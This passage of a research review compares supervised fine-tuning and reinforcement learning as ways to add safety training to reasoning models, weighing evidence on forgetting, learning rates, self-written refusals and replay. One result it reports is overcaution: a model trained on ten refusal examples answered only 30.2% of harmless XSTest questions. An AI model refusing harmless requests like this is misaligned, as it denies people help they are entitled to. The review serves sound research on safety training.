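Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, provide evidence that the weight changes made by RL are fragile. They merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models by several methods, the simplest of which averages their weights. Merging two RL-trained models lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems below the average of the two, while merging two SFT models raised it. The changes in the two RL-trained models were nearly at right angles, so averaging halved each model's changes and added unrelated ones from the other.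 However, the SFT models started with lower accuracy and had more room to improve, and averaging two models is not the same as training one of them on refusals.

Changing a weight also does not necessarily harm the ability that depends on it. Zhu and colleagues found that RL tends to avoid the principal weights, which SFT alters most, so the largest changes from safety fine-tuning may fall on weights that RL mostly left alone. SFT on a model's own solutions probably changes few weights, yet in *Emergent Slow Thinking* it still caused a sharp drop in performance. On balance, the evidence suggests that SFT can easily disturb abilities learned through RL, but that the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much ability a model loses.

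### Attention heads before and after training

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model uses to answer chemistry questions. They searched for a small set of heads that changed the model's answer when their outputs were replaced with those from an altered question. In the original model, this set contained 297 heads (51.6% of all heads). They then trained the model on science questions and repeated the search. The new set included 52% of those 297 heads after SFT and 68% after RL.

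The set of heads found after SFT included 52% of the original ones. This is barely above chance, because the set contained about 46% of all the heads and a random set of that size would have included about 46% of the original ones. For RL, the overlap was 68%, well above the 51% expected by chance. SFT may have reorganised the model thoroughly, or the search may be unstable and pick different heads each time. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would help to tell which.

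Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe the RL model as the SFT model trained further with RL. If so, the higher overlap suggests that RL brought some of the original heads back into use, which resembles the recovery in *Emergent Slow Thinking*. In a separate comparison over two passes through the data, the share of original heads rose from 69.8% to 72.5% during RL and fell from 63.5% to 59.0% during SFT.

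In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a matching contrast in the models' output. SFT shifted token probabilities broadly, while RL changed them selectively. Both results suggest that safety training would disturb a model more if done by SFT than by RL. They do not show what happens to an ability that RL produced, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues traced only heads that the model used before either kind of training.

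### Whether RL creates reasoning ability

How much a model can lose also depends on what RL gave it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

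Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. After they excluded one ambiguous case, five of the six problems had at least one sound chain of thought. They also found that distilled models could solve problems their base models could not, which suggests that distillation adds new ways of reasoning.

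Hochlehnert and colleagues dispute part of this account because they found no consistent fall in pass@k after RL. However, they tested at most ten attempts, fewer than the base models usually needed to catch up, and their results show some of the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 with ten. Over the same range, the distilled model s1.1-7B increased its lead from 5.7 points to 13.5. But on AIME 2025, DeepScaleR kept about half of its lead at ten attempts.

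*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues in reply that RL with a curriculum (a planned order of training problems) can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues based their conclusion on the RL methods used in early 2025 and left open whether better ones could create new abilities.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, RL raises this to 60%, and safety training lowers it to 5%. Accuracy with one attempt drops by 55 percentage points, a serious loss for a user. But given 64 attempts, the safety-tuned model would still solve the problem at least once 96% of the time, compared with 73% for the base model. Brief retraining could plausibly restore its reliability, because the model still produces correct solutions that training can reinforce.

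If RL had created the ability, the base model would almost never solve the problem, and safety training could return the model to that state. Further RL would then have few successes to reward, and relearning the ability could take as long as the original training.

If Yue and colleagues are right, distilled models may be more likely than RL-trained ones to lose abilities permanently, since distillation gives them abilities that their base models lacked. Experiments on distilled models would then overstate the permanent damage to models such as DeepSeek-R1. But skills that a model had before RL may also be at risk, since the mathematics score in Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiment fell below its pre-RL level.

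A direct test would take problems that the RL-trained model solves but its base model never does, even in hundreds of attempts, and check whether the model can still solve them after safety training. The test would need a control for ordinary fluctuation. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models gain and lose correct solutions throughout reasoning training, and that drawing answers from several saved versions of a model raised pass@k by 4 to 19 points. A model would therefore stop solving some problems after any further training, including more training on mathematics.

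## The source of the training data and the strength of training

Researchers explain the losses from SFT in two ways. Some attribute them to the source of the training text. SFT is usually off-policy, which means the model learns to imitate answers it would rarely have written itself, so these researchers expect on-policy training to avoid the damage. Others attribute the losses to the strength of training, especially a learning rate that is too high, regardless of where the text came from. If the source is the problem, developers should rewrite their safety data or switch to RL, which can take many times as long, whereas if the strength is the problem, they may only need to change a few settings.

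### Why on-policy training may forget less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT and RL as ways to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Both methods used the same prompts. In the SFT runs, DeepSeek-R1 supplied the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. The RL runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

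A single choice of settings could favour one method, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and older abilities. RL improved the new tasks while scores on six older tests, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing older abilities. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses elsewhere. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

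The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. A developer can calculate it without testing any of the model's old abilities. They studied this measurement in a small image-recognition network trained to label both handwritten digits and clothing. The new task was to give any label with the same parity as the digit, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4.

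Across RL and several kinds of SFT, a single curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the image network forgot about clothing. In the language models, the figure was 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58% of the variation in the image network.

The digit task also shows why RL tends to stop at a nearby solution. Suppose the network gives the label 4 a probability of 0.4, the label 8 a probability of 0.2 and the odd labels 0.4 in total when it sees a picture of a 4. RL rewards both even labels. The nearest perfect solution drops the odd labels and keeps the ratio between the even ones, which gives 4 a probability of 2/3 and 8 a probability of 1/3. The KL divergence of this solution from the starting point is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If the SFT data label every even digit as 8, the trained network is also always right, but its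 divergence is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, which is about three times as large.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect solution. The proof assumes a family of models with a simple geometric form that neural networks generally lack. It also uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one that predicted forgetting best, though both directions predicted it well in the image network (93% and 96%).

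Two further experiments test the explanation more directly. In the first, the researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original output. When they used these labels for SFT, the network forgot even less than under RL. In the second, they compared four training methods on the chemistry task, which differed in whether the text was on-policy and whether the model also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods preserved old abilities better, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. On this evidence, SFT is harmless if its examples are close enough to what the model already does.

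The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If a model already refuses a harmful request in one attempt out of ten, getting it to refuse every time in its own words requires a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. If SFT trains the model to produce one particular sentence that initially has a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 13.8. DirectRefusal would therefore change the model much more than refusing requires. RL can't teach refusal to a model that never refuses, because there are no refusals to reward.

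### Doubts about the KL explanation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast between SFT and RL in Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, the researchers used only correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives their results for the 8B Llama model in percentage points. "Lost elsewhere" is the average drop on the other tests, which included mathematics and two safety tests, and a negative number is a small gain.

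| New task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost elsewhere | RL: gained | RL: lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from RL changed little in most runs, so the penalty does not explain the result. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began did not prevent forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own MMLU answers lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on a larger model's answers. Forgetting became mild or disappeared only when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

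These results fit poorly with the idea that KL divergence determines forgetting. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across all of Chen and colleagues' runs with two small models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a divergence of 3.0, but only 11.9 points after SFT on the other model's answers, with a divergence of 9.2. RL had both the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, but divergence did not correctly predict which kind of SFT would cause the larger loss.

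In a simulation of the two methods with simple bell-shaped distributions, RL preserved the old behaviour when the new target was close to something the model already did, but the model began to lose that behaviour as the target moved further away. For a model that complies with nearly every harmful request, refusing may be far enough from its current behaviour to cause the same loss.

Both papers are about how a model learns the new task, and "RL forgets less" means that RL on that task does less damage to older abilities. Neither paper tests whether abilities learned through RL are hard to erase. In the one direct case so far, Sabbaghi and colleagues' model learned mathematics through RL and lost 30.7 points after SFT on programming. The two papers' finding therefore supports using RL in the safety stage for a model such as DeepSeek-R1, but it gives no reason to expect that the model's reasoning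 will withstand safety training by SFT.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, applied the first explanation to safety data. They had the model they were about to train rewrite each chain of thought and answer from existing safety datasets in its own words. If the new version ran past 5,000 tokens or contained remarks about the rewording task, they kept the original. They then trained all the weights of s1.1-7B, a distilled model, for five passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same settings Huang and colleagues used in *Safety Tax*.

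Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows the scores afterwards.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, reworded text | Safe, original text | Safe, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
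| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording helped with all three datasets, but the model still lost between 9 and 16 points. The gain was largest for the two datasets with rigid templates. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence, and R1-ACT takes every request through the same three steps. STAR-1 already contains varied, detailed reasoning, and rewording it gained only 3.4 points. The change of source may not explain all of the improvement, because a reasoning model that restates a template 1,000 times will also make the examples more varied and perhaps longer.

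The test scores from Xie and colleagues may be unreliable. The Qwen chat model they list for comparison scored only 19.2% on MATH-500, but *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports 72.3% for the same model on 4,500 problems from the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. Xie and colleagues' limit of 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together probably doesn't explain the low score, because a chat model's short solutions would normally fit. More likely, the scoring program failed to recognise many correct answers.

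The limit probably did affect s1.1-7B, which reasons at length. It scored 28.7% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, half the chat model's 57.4%. Its score fell to as low as 4.3% after safety training with R1-ACT and to 7.6% with reworded STAR-1. Random guessing on ten-option questions would give about 10%, so these models must often have given no answer that the program accepted. Part of the reported loss therefore comes from responses that were unfinished, gave no answer or did not use the expected format.

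Xie and colleagues' run on s1.1-32B can be compared with *Safety Tax*, because both groups trained the model on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. Their GPQA scores after training are almost identical, at 35.4%, but on MATH-500 Xie and colleagues report 74.4% and Huang and colleagues 48.8%. Rewording raised Xie and colleagues' MATH-500 score to 85.0%, a gain of 10.6 points, which is less than half the 25.6-point difference between the two groups. The benefit of rewording is credible because it appears in both models and all three datasets, but its size is uncertain.

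#### More data and more rewording

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained the 7B model on 100, 300 or 600 examples from DirectRefusal. Math accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600, and the model's solutions became less similar to the original model's. They then kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many the model had reworded. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were reworded to 66.4% when all were.

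The run with 600 examples in the first experiment and the run with no rewording in the second should be the same, but they scored 16.4% and 29.0%. Chance differences between runs or in the choice of examples can apparently change the score by more than 12 points. The 37-point improvement from rewording is too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller steps in between provide little evidence.

Xie and colleagues conclude that a shift away from the model's original output is a main cause of the lost reasoning. Their measure of similarity cannot establish this, because they compared solutions to mathematics problems, and a model that no longer solves the problems will write solutions unlike the original ones. The shift could therefore be an effect of the damage. The first experiment also changed the strength of training, since 600 examples produce six times as many updates as 100 for the same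 number of passes through the data.

Much of that training may have been unnecessary. With ten examples from STAR-1, the model's average safety score reached 98.2%, about the same as with 1,000. Ten examples from DirectRefusal gave 89.3%. But the small sets did not teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from those that only sound alarming. It answered all the harmless XSTest questions before training and only 30.2% of them after training on ten STAR-1 examples. Xie and colleagues give no reasoning scores for these models, which would have shown how much minimal safety training reduces reasoning ability.

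A test with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory, suggests that a reasoning model can become safe without a measurable loss of reasoning. The learning rate was one fifth of the rate in the main experiment. With reworded data, the 7B model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and its reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2%. With the original data, reasoning was also intact at 58.0%, but the safety scores on all three sets of harmful prompts were identical to those of the model before safety training. The original data may therefore have had no effect at all in that run, so the comparison can't show what rewording contributed.

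#### Refusals that the model writes itself

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on responses it had written itself. For each harmful prompt, they told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then recorded its reasoning and refusal. The model answered harmless prompts without this instruction. After a classifier removed unsafe responses, they trained the model on the rest without the instruction, using LoRA at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

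DeepSeek's distilled 8B model had almost the same reasoning average after training on self-written data (67.6%) as before (67.7%). The average fell to 64.1% after training on SafeChain and 64.5% after STAR-1, which both contain text from other models. However, STAR-1 made this model safer. In Qwen3-4B, the self-written data reduced harmful responses on one test from 38.2% to 9.6%, while the reasoning average rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

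The best evidence that the source matters comes from Lee and colleagues, who had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model write safety data in the same way, then trained each on the other's text. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points in reasoning after training on the DeepSeek model's text, but only half a point after training on its own. Some of the damage came from the mismatch between the model and the data, not just from the quality of the answers. Imitating a weaker model could have pulled Qwen down towards that model's score of 53.8%, but Qwen fell to about 42%.

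Other results from Lee and colleagues show that training on unfamiliar text need not do much harm. DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning average by only 0.2 points, and Qwen3-8B's rose by 1.9. The fixed sentence is no more natural for these models than for s1.1-7B, which lost 39 points. Lee and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and the training also had a weaker effect on safety. After DirectRefusal, Qwen3-8B still gave harmful responses to 24.4% of prompts on one test, down from 35.1%.

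### Safety training by RL

RL is the most on-policy method, because the model writes new responses throughout training. For *Beyond SFT*, researchers at Michigan State University and IBM trained each of two models on the requests from STAR-1, once by SFT on the written responses and once by RL. The RL training used a reward model to score responses and included a KL penalty. They tested reasoning on GPQA, MATH-500 and two years of AIME, and the averages below are means of those four scores.

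| Safety training | DeepSeek distilled 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 67.7 |
| RL | 55.9 | 68.5 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5 | 68.1 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7 | 64.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6 | 59.9 |

The averages in *Beyond SFT* support a narrower claim than its conclusion that SFT degrades reasoning and RL does not. When SFT used the same requests as RL, it did not lower either model's average score, although the 7B model lost slightly on GPQA. RL finished 1.4 points ahead of SFT in one model and 0.4 in the other, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 1.2 points. The clear losses came from SFT on the other two datasets, which differ in both requests and responses.

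RL made both models somewhat safer than SFT on STAR-1 did. On one refusal benchmark, the 7B model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.59 after SFT and 0.66 after RL. But RL can still weaken reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, plain PPO and GRPO both lowered the distilled 7B model's reasoning average.

The researchers suggest that RL preserves a model's tendency to consider alternatives. They made each version of the 7B model follow the original model's solutions to AIME problems and measured its uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Uncertainty was 3.12 in the original model, 3.00 after RL and 2.73 after SFT. The lower value after SFT might indicate less exploration, but SFT did not lower the model's AIME scores.

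On-policy training is also slow. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own method, which trains a model on data it wrote itself, on Qwen3-0.6B. The model averaged 45.0% in reasoning before safety training. Their method took about 3 hours, including writing the data, and left the average at 44.0%. RL took 21 hours and left it at 45.7%, but improved safety less than their method did. On-policy distillation, with the instructed model as teacher, also left it at 45.7% and matched their method on safety, but took 37 hours.

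### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi and colleagues dispute the claim that SFT causes forgetting because its text is off-policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to use software tools and changed only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples that contribute to each update.

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
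| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT, stronger | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SFT, gentler | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower than the stronger run on the new task but retained 9.27 more points on the old ones. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. A developer who chose settings by the new task alone would pick the stronger run and lose nearly 11 points on older abilities to get one more question right.

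The gentler run differed mainly in making smaller updates. With about 4,000 examples and two passes, it made about 506 updates at a batch size of 16, while the other run made about 126 at a batch size of 64. The number of updates times the learning rate was only about 20% lower in the gentler run, yet it did far less damage. Joshi and colleagues could not tell harmful runs from harmless ones by how far the weights had moved or by the loss on the new task, so a developer has to test old abilities directly.

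Joshi and colleagues also reran several experiments from *Retaining by Doing*. Chen and colleagues state a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their larger models, but their released training script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate, Joshi and colleagues reproduced the severe forgetting: the 8B Llama model gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 elsewhere. At 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a smaller batch size, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing, and both results were slightly better than RL's. In a 1-billion-parameter model, gentler SFT reduced forgetting from 24.0 points to 2.7, but the model still learned more with RL and lost only 0.1.

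This objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128, and compared only the best results. These ranges included the settings of Joshi and colleagues' gentler run, and RL still did better than SFT. But Shenfeld and colleagues used a smaller model than Joshi and colleagues did, and even lower learning rates might have narrowed the gap.

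On-policy training also kept an advantage on the hardest of Joshi and colleagues' own tasks, questions from the American bar exam. They compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model that is given the worked solution supplies the target for each token. When the loss on older abilities was limited to 3 points, SFT raised the exam score by 7.3 points and self-distillation raised it by 18.5. With the settings that gave the best overall balance, the model lost about 19 points in mathematics after SFT and about 2 after self-distillation.

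#### From new skills to refusals

None of these experiments taught safety as a new task. They included jailbreak resistance and refusal of harmful requests only among the older abilities the model was supposed to keep. They also started from chat models without long chains of thought. Results from safety training nevertheless support the same conclusion. Three groups trained 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on STAR-1 for five passes at different learning rates.

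| Experiment | Starting model | Learning rate | GPQA lost | Average lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled 7B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| *Beyond SFT* | DeepSeek distilled 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The losses are smaller at lower learning rates, and the training text is the same in every row. However, the table does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, because the first row has a different starting model and the short token limit, and the averages cover different tests. The last two rows share a starting model but differ by less than three points on GPQA, or about six questions. Still, the model in the last row became much safer, with its score on one safety benchmark rising from 0.37 to 0.76.

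Gentle training may work better for teaching refusal than for teaching chemistry or law, because reasoning models need few examples to learn to refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks and sound judgement about borderline requests are probably harder to teach, and a low learning rate might not teach them fully.

A second result that probably carries over is that scores fall more on free-form tests than on multiple-choice ones. At the highest learning rates, Joshi and colleagues found losses of 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers, such as mathematics and programming, but only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Long reasoning is also free-form writing, which is another reason not to judge a safety-trained model only by MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

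Lowering the learning rate does not always preserve a model's abilities. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes reasoning models that stop writing valid chains of thought during ordinary fine-tuning, sometimes while still giving accurate final answers. In one 8-billion-parameter model, lower rates delayed the collapse but did not remove the underlying trade-off, based on single runs at rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

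*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case where a lower learning rate did more damage. After one pass of training on reasoning examples, a 14-billion-parameter base model's instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% at 1 × 10⁻⁵. A second pass at the lower rate barely helped. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a large loss, with general abilities dropping by an average of 33.2 points after SFT.

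### Separating the two explanations

The two explanations overlap, because text further from a model's own output needs stronger training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes this link in specialist training. Models that had seen some of the specialist text during pretraining started closer to it, needed less adaptation and forgot less. The others needed more aggressive training to catch up. The source of the text affects which way and how far the weights must move, while the learning rate sets the size of each step.

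The source of the training data and the strength of training together explain most of the evidence. The worst losses, in s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, came from training at a high learning rate on repetitive text that the models had not written themselves. Changing either factor helped. Rewording the text recovered 30 points at the same high learning rate, and training two Qwen3 models with LoRA on much the same refusals did almost no harm. Training on a model's own answers still caused forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for which Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

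Training strength seems to explain more of the largest losses than the source of the data does. Changing strength alone eliminated a 33-point loss. But strength does not explain everything, because Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when trained on another model's text even with LoRA and a low learning rate, and on-policy training kept its advantage on the bar exam after careful tuning of both methods. The source probably matters most when the text is very unfamiliar to the model or the new task is hard to learn.

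An experiment could separate the effect of the data's source from that of training strength by varying both at once. Researchers would start with an RL-trained reasoning model and a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. They would prepare three sets of responses: another model's responses, the same responses rephrased by the reasoning model, and the reasoning model's own responses. All three should have similar lengths and equally varied wording, so that the effect of repetitive wording is not mistaken for the effect of using another model's responses. Researchers would train the reasoning model on each set at five learning rates and two batch sizes, with three repetitions of each combination. At 15 minutes per run, as in *Safety Tax*, the 90 runs would take less than a day.

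The comparison should be between the reasoning scores of models that are equally safe and equally unlikely to refuse harmless requests. Otherwise, a low learning rate would look good just because the model had learned little from the safety training. Suppose that, at the best settings for each dataset, the model loses 6 points when trained on text it didn't write and 1 point when trained on its own. The source would then matter apart from the strength of training, and developers would have reason to pay for self-written data or RL. If the loss were 1 point in both cases, they could keep their existing safety data and train on it more gently.

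## Replaying reasoning data during safety training

Replay adds examples of the earlier skill to the safety data, so that the model keeps training on mathematics or programming while it learns to refuse. The safety examples themselves stay the same, whereas rewording them or lowering the learning rate changes how the model learns to refuse. Replay is a standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting, but few researchers have tested it on long reasoning, and it made little visible difference in those tests.

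### How replay works

The developer first collects examples of the skill to be protected, either from the original training data or from the model itself. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using both. Jupiter-N's developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, a reasoning model whose post-training data are public, and mixed some of those data into the new training. They also had the unmodified model answer chat prompts, with and without a chain of thought, and added some of its longer reasoning. Most reasoning models are released without their training data, so outside groups usually have to rely on text the model writes.

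The developer then chooses p, the share of replay in the mixture, and the model minimises

(1 − p) × safety loss + p × reasoning loss

In the earlier example with two weights, the reasoning gradient was (2, 1), the safety gradient was (−1, 1), and a safety step raised the reasoning loss by 0.1. If a fraction p of the training mixture is replayed reasoning data, each step changes the reasoning loss by 0.1 × (1 − 6p), so the loss stops rising when p = 1/6. At that fraction, safety training is slower, because each step lowers the safety loss by 0.15 instead of 0.2.

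If RL has converged, the gradient of the reasoning loss is close to zero, so replay has almost no effect on the first step of safety training. Once safety training has moved the weights, this gradient grows and pulls them back, most strongly in the directions where the reasoning loss rises steeply. Replay can therefore correct damage that the initial gradient did not indicate, but only to abilities that the replayed examples use.

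The share of replayed data also depends on whether the developer counts examples or tokens. If a developer mixes 10 math solutions of 10,000 tokens each with 90 refusals of 200 tokens each, the solutions make up 10% of the examples but 85% of the tokens. Software that averages the loss over all tokens would then train the model mostly on mathematics.

### Stored solutions or fresh attempts

A developer can store complete solutions and train the model to reproduce them by SFT, or store only the problems and let the model solve them again for a reward. SAVeR² takes the second approach but combines it with gradient projection and a KL penalty, so its overall results do not show how much replay contributed.

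Rewarding fresh attempts may protect an RL-trained skill better than SFT on stored solutions, because any valid method can earn the reward. SFT reinforces only the demonstrated methods, according to the theory in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Suppose a model can solve the juggler problem by halving 16 twice or by dividing it by 4. Under that theory, SFT on a stored solution that halves twice would not protect the division method.

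Training on fresh attempts also focuses on the problems the model is starting to fail. With DeepSeek-R1's scoring, a problem solved in all 16 attempts gives no reward signal. If safety training reduces this to 12, each wrong attempt scores about −1.73, and training makes such attempts less likely. By contrast, training on a stored solution keeps changing the weights even if the model still solves the problem every time.

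*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) offers a partial remedy for this. Its method stores correct solutions from a base model and replays them through SFT during RL, but only when the model being trained has become less likely to write them than the base model was. In safety training, a developer could instead compare against the model from just before the safety stage.

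Replay by SFT might itself do some damage, as SFT on a model's own solutions did in *Emergent Slow Thinking*. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) suggests that SFT's larger weight changes overwrite the ones RL made.

No published experiment appears to compare stored solutions with fresh attempts during safety training. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who saved the text a model wrote throughout an RL run and used it for SFT. The resulting model learned the new task slightly less well than the model trained with RL and forgot slightly more. Fixed text can therefore do nearly as well as RL if it comes from an RL run. However, the saved text came from training on the new task, and replay would use text from the old one.

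### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

OpenAI used a form of replay in InstructGPT's RL stage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a term to the RL objective that rewarded the model for predicting text from its original pretraining data. They multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every RL attempt, which doubled the training time.

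With a few worked examples in the prompt, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test. The RL-trained versions scored 52.0 without replay and 69.9 with it. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, GPT-3 scored 35.3, and the RL-trained versions scored 27.8 without replay and 33.3 with it. Replay helped less on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, and the RL-trained versions scored 13.1 without replay and 15.2 with it. A model trained by SFT alone scored 15.8, so RL probably caused little of that loss.

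Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than replay. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength, and scores on the two tests still did not fully recover. Raters liked the models' answers about equally with and without replay. But the training prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness, and the finished model would still explain how to steal from a grocery store. The experiment shows that replay can protect abilities from pretraining during RL, but it did not test whether replay interferes with learning to refuse.

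### How little replay is enough

Much less pretraining text may be enough in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including mathematics problems, legal documents and emails. They varied the share of pretraining text from 0 to 5% across 1,500 runs. They conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, with little effect on how well the model learns the new text.

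They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text and fitted it with the formula

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the share of pretraining text. A, B, E, α and β are constants that depend on the kind of text. Replay reduces the first term as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger would. For mathematics problems, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay cuts that term by about 96%. For Wikipedia articles, B is 287 and α is 0.53, so 1% replay cuts it by only about half. The Wikipedia text was more similar to the pretraining data, and Bethune and colleagues found that unfamiliar text both caused more forgetting and benefited more from replay.

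The 1% figure probably does not apply to a short safety stage. The runs lasted 12,000 steps, so even with 32 sequences per step, 1% amounts to about 3,800 sequences of pretraining text. In a safety dataset of 1,000 examples, 1% would be ten solutions. In addition, the loss on pretraining text averages over ordinary predictions, so it could stay almost constant while a model loses the ability to complete a 10,000-token proof.

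### Replay with unsuitable data

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues tested replay as an alternative to their gradient projection method. They fine-tuned two chat models on 10,000 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini, then repeated the training with 10,000 general chat examples added. The StrongREJECT score below measures safety under two jailbreak attacks, and higher is better in every column.

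| Model and training | StrongREJECT | Instruction following | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety SFT | 90.5 | 57.3 | 34.2 | 72.0 |
| Safety SFT with replay | 70.4 | 53.4 | 23.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 22.9 | 71.1 |
| Safety SFT | 97.3 | 57.1 | 24.6 | 70.0 |
| Safety SFT with replay | 71.4 | 58.6 | 23.4 | 67.4 |

Replay lowered both models' safety scores by more than 20 points and did very little to protect their abilities. Safety training alone had not changed Qwen's GPQA score, but the score fell to about the level of random guessing when the chat data was added. Replay helped most clearly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where Qwen's score recovered from 0.8% to 3.5%, about where it had started.

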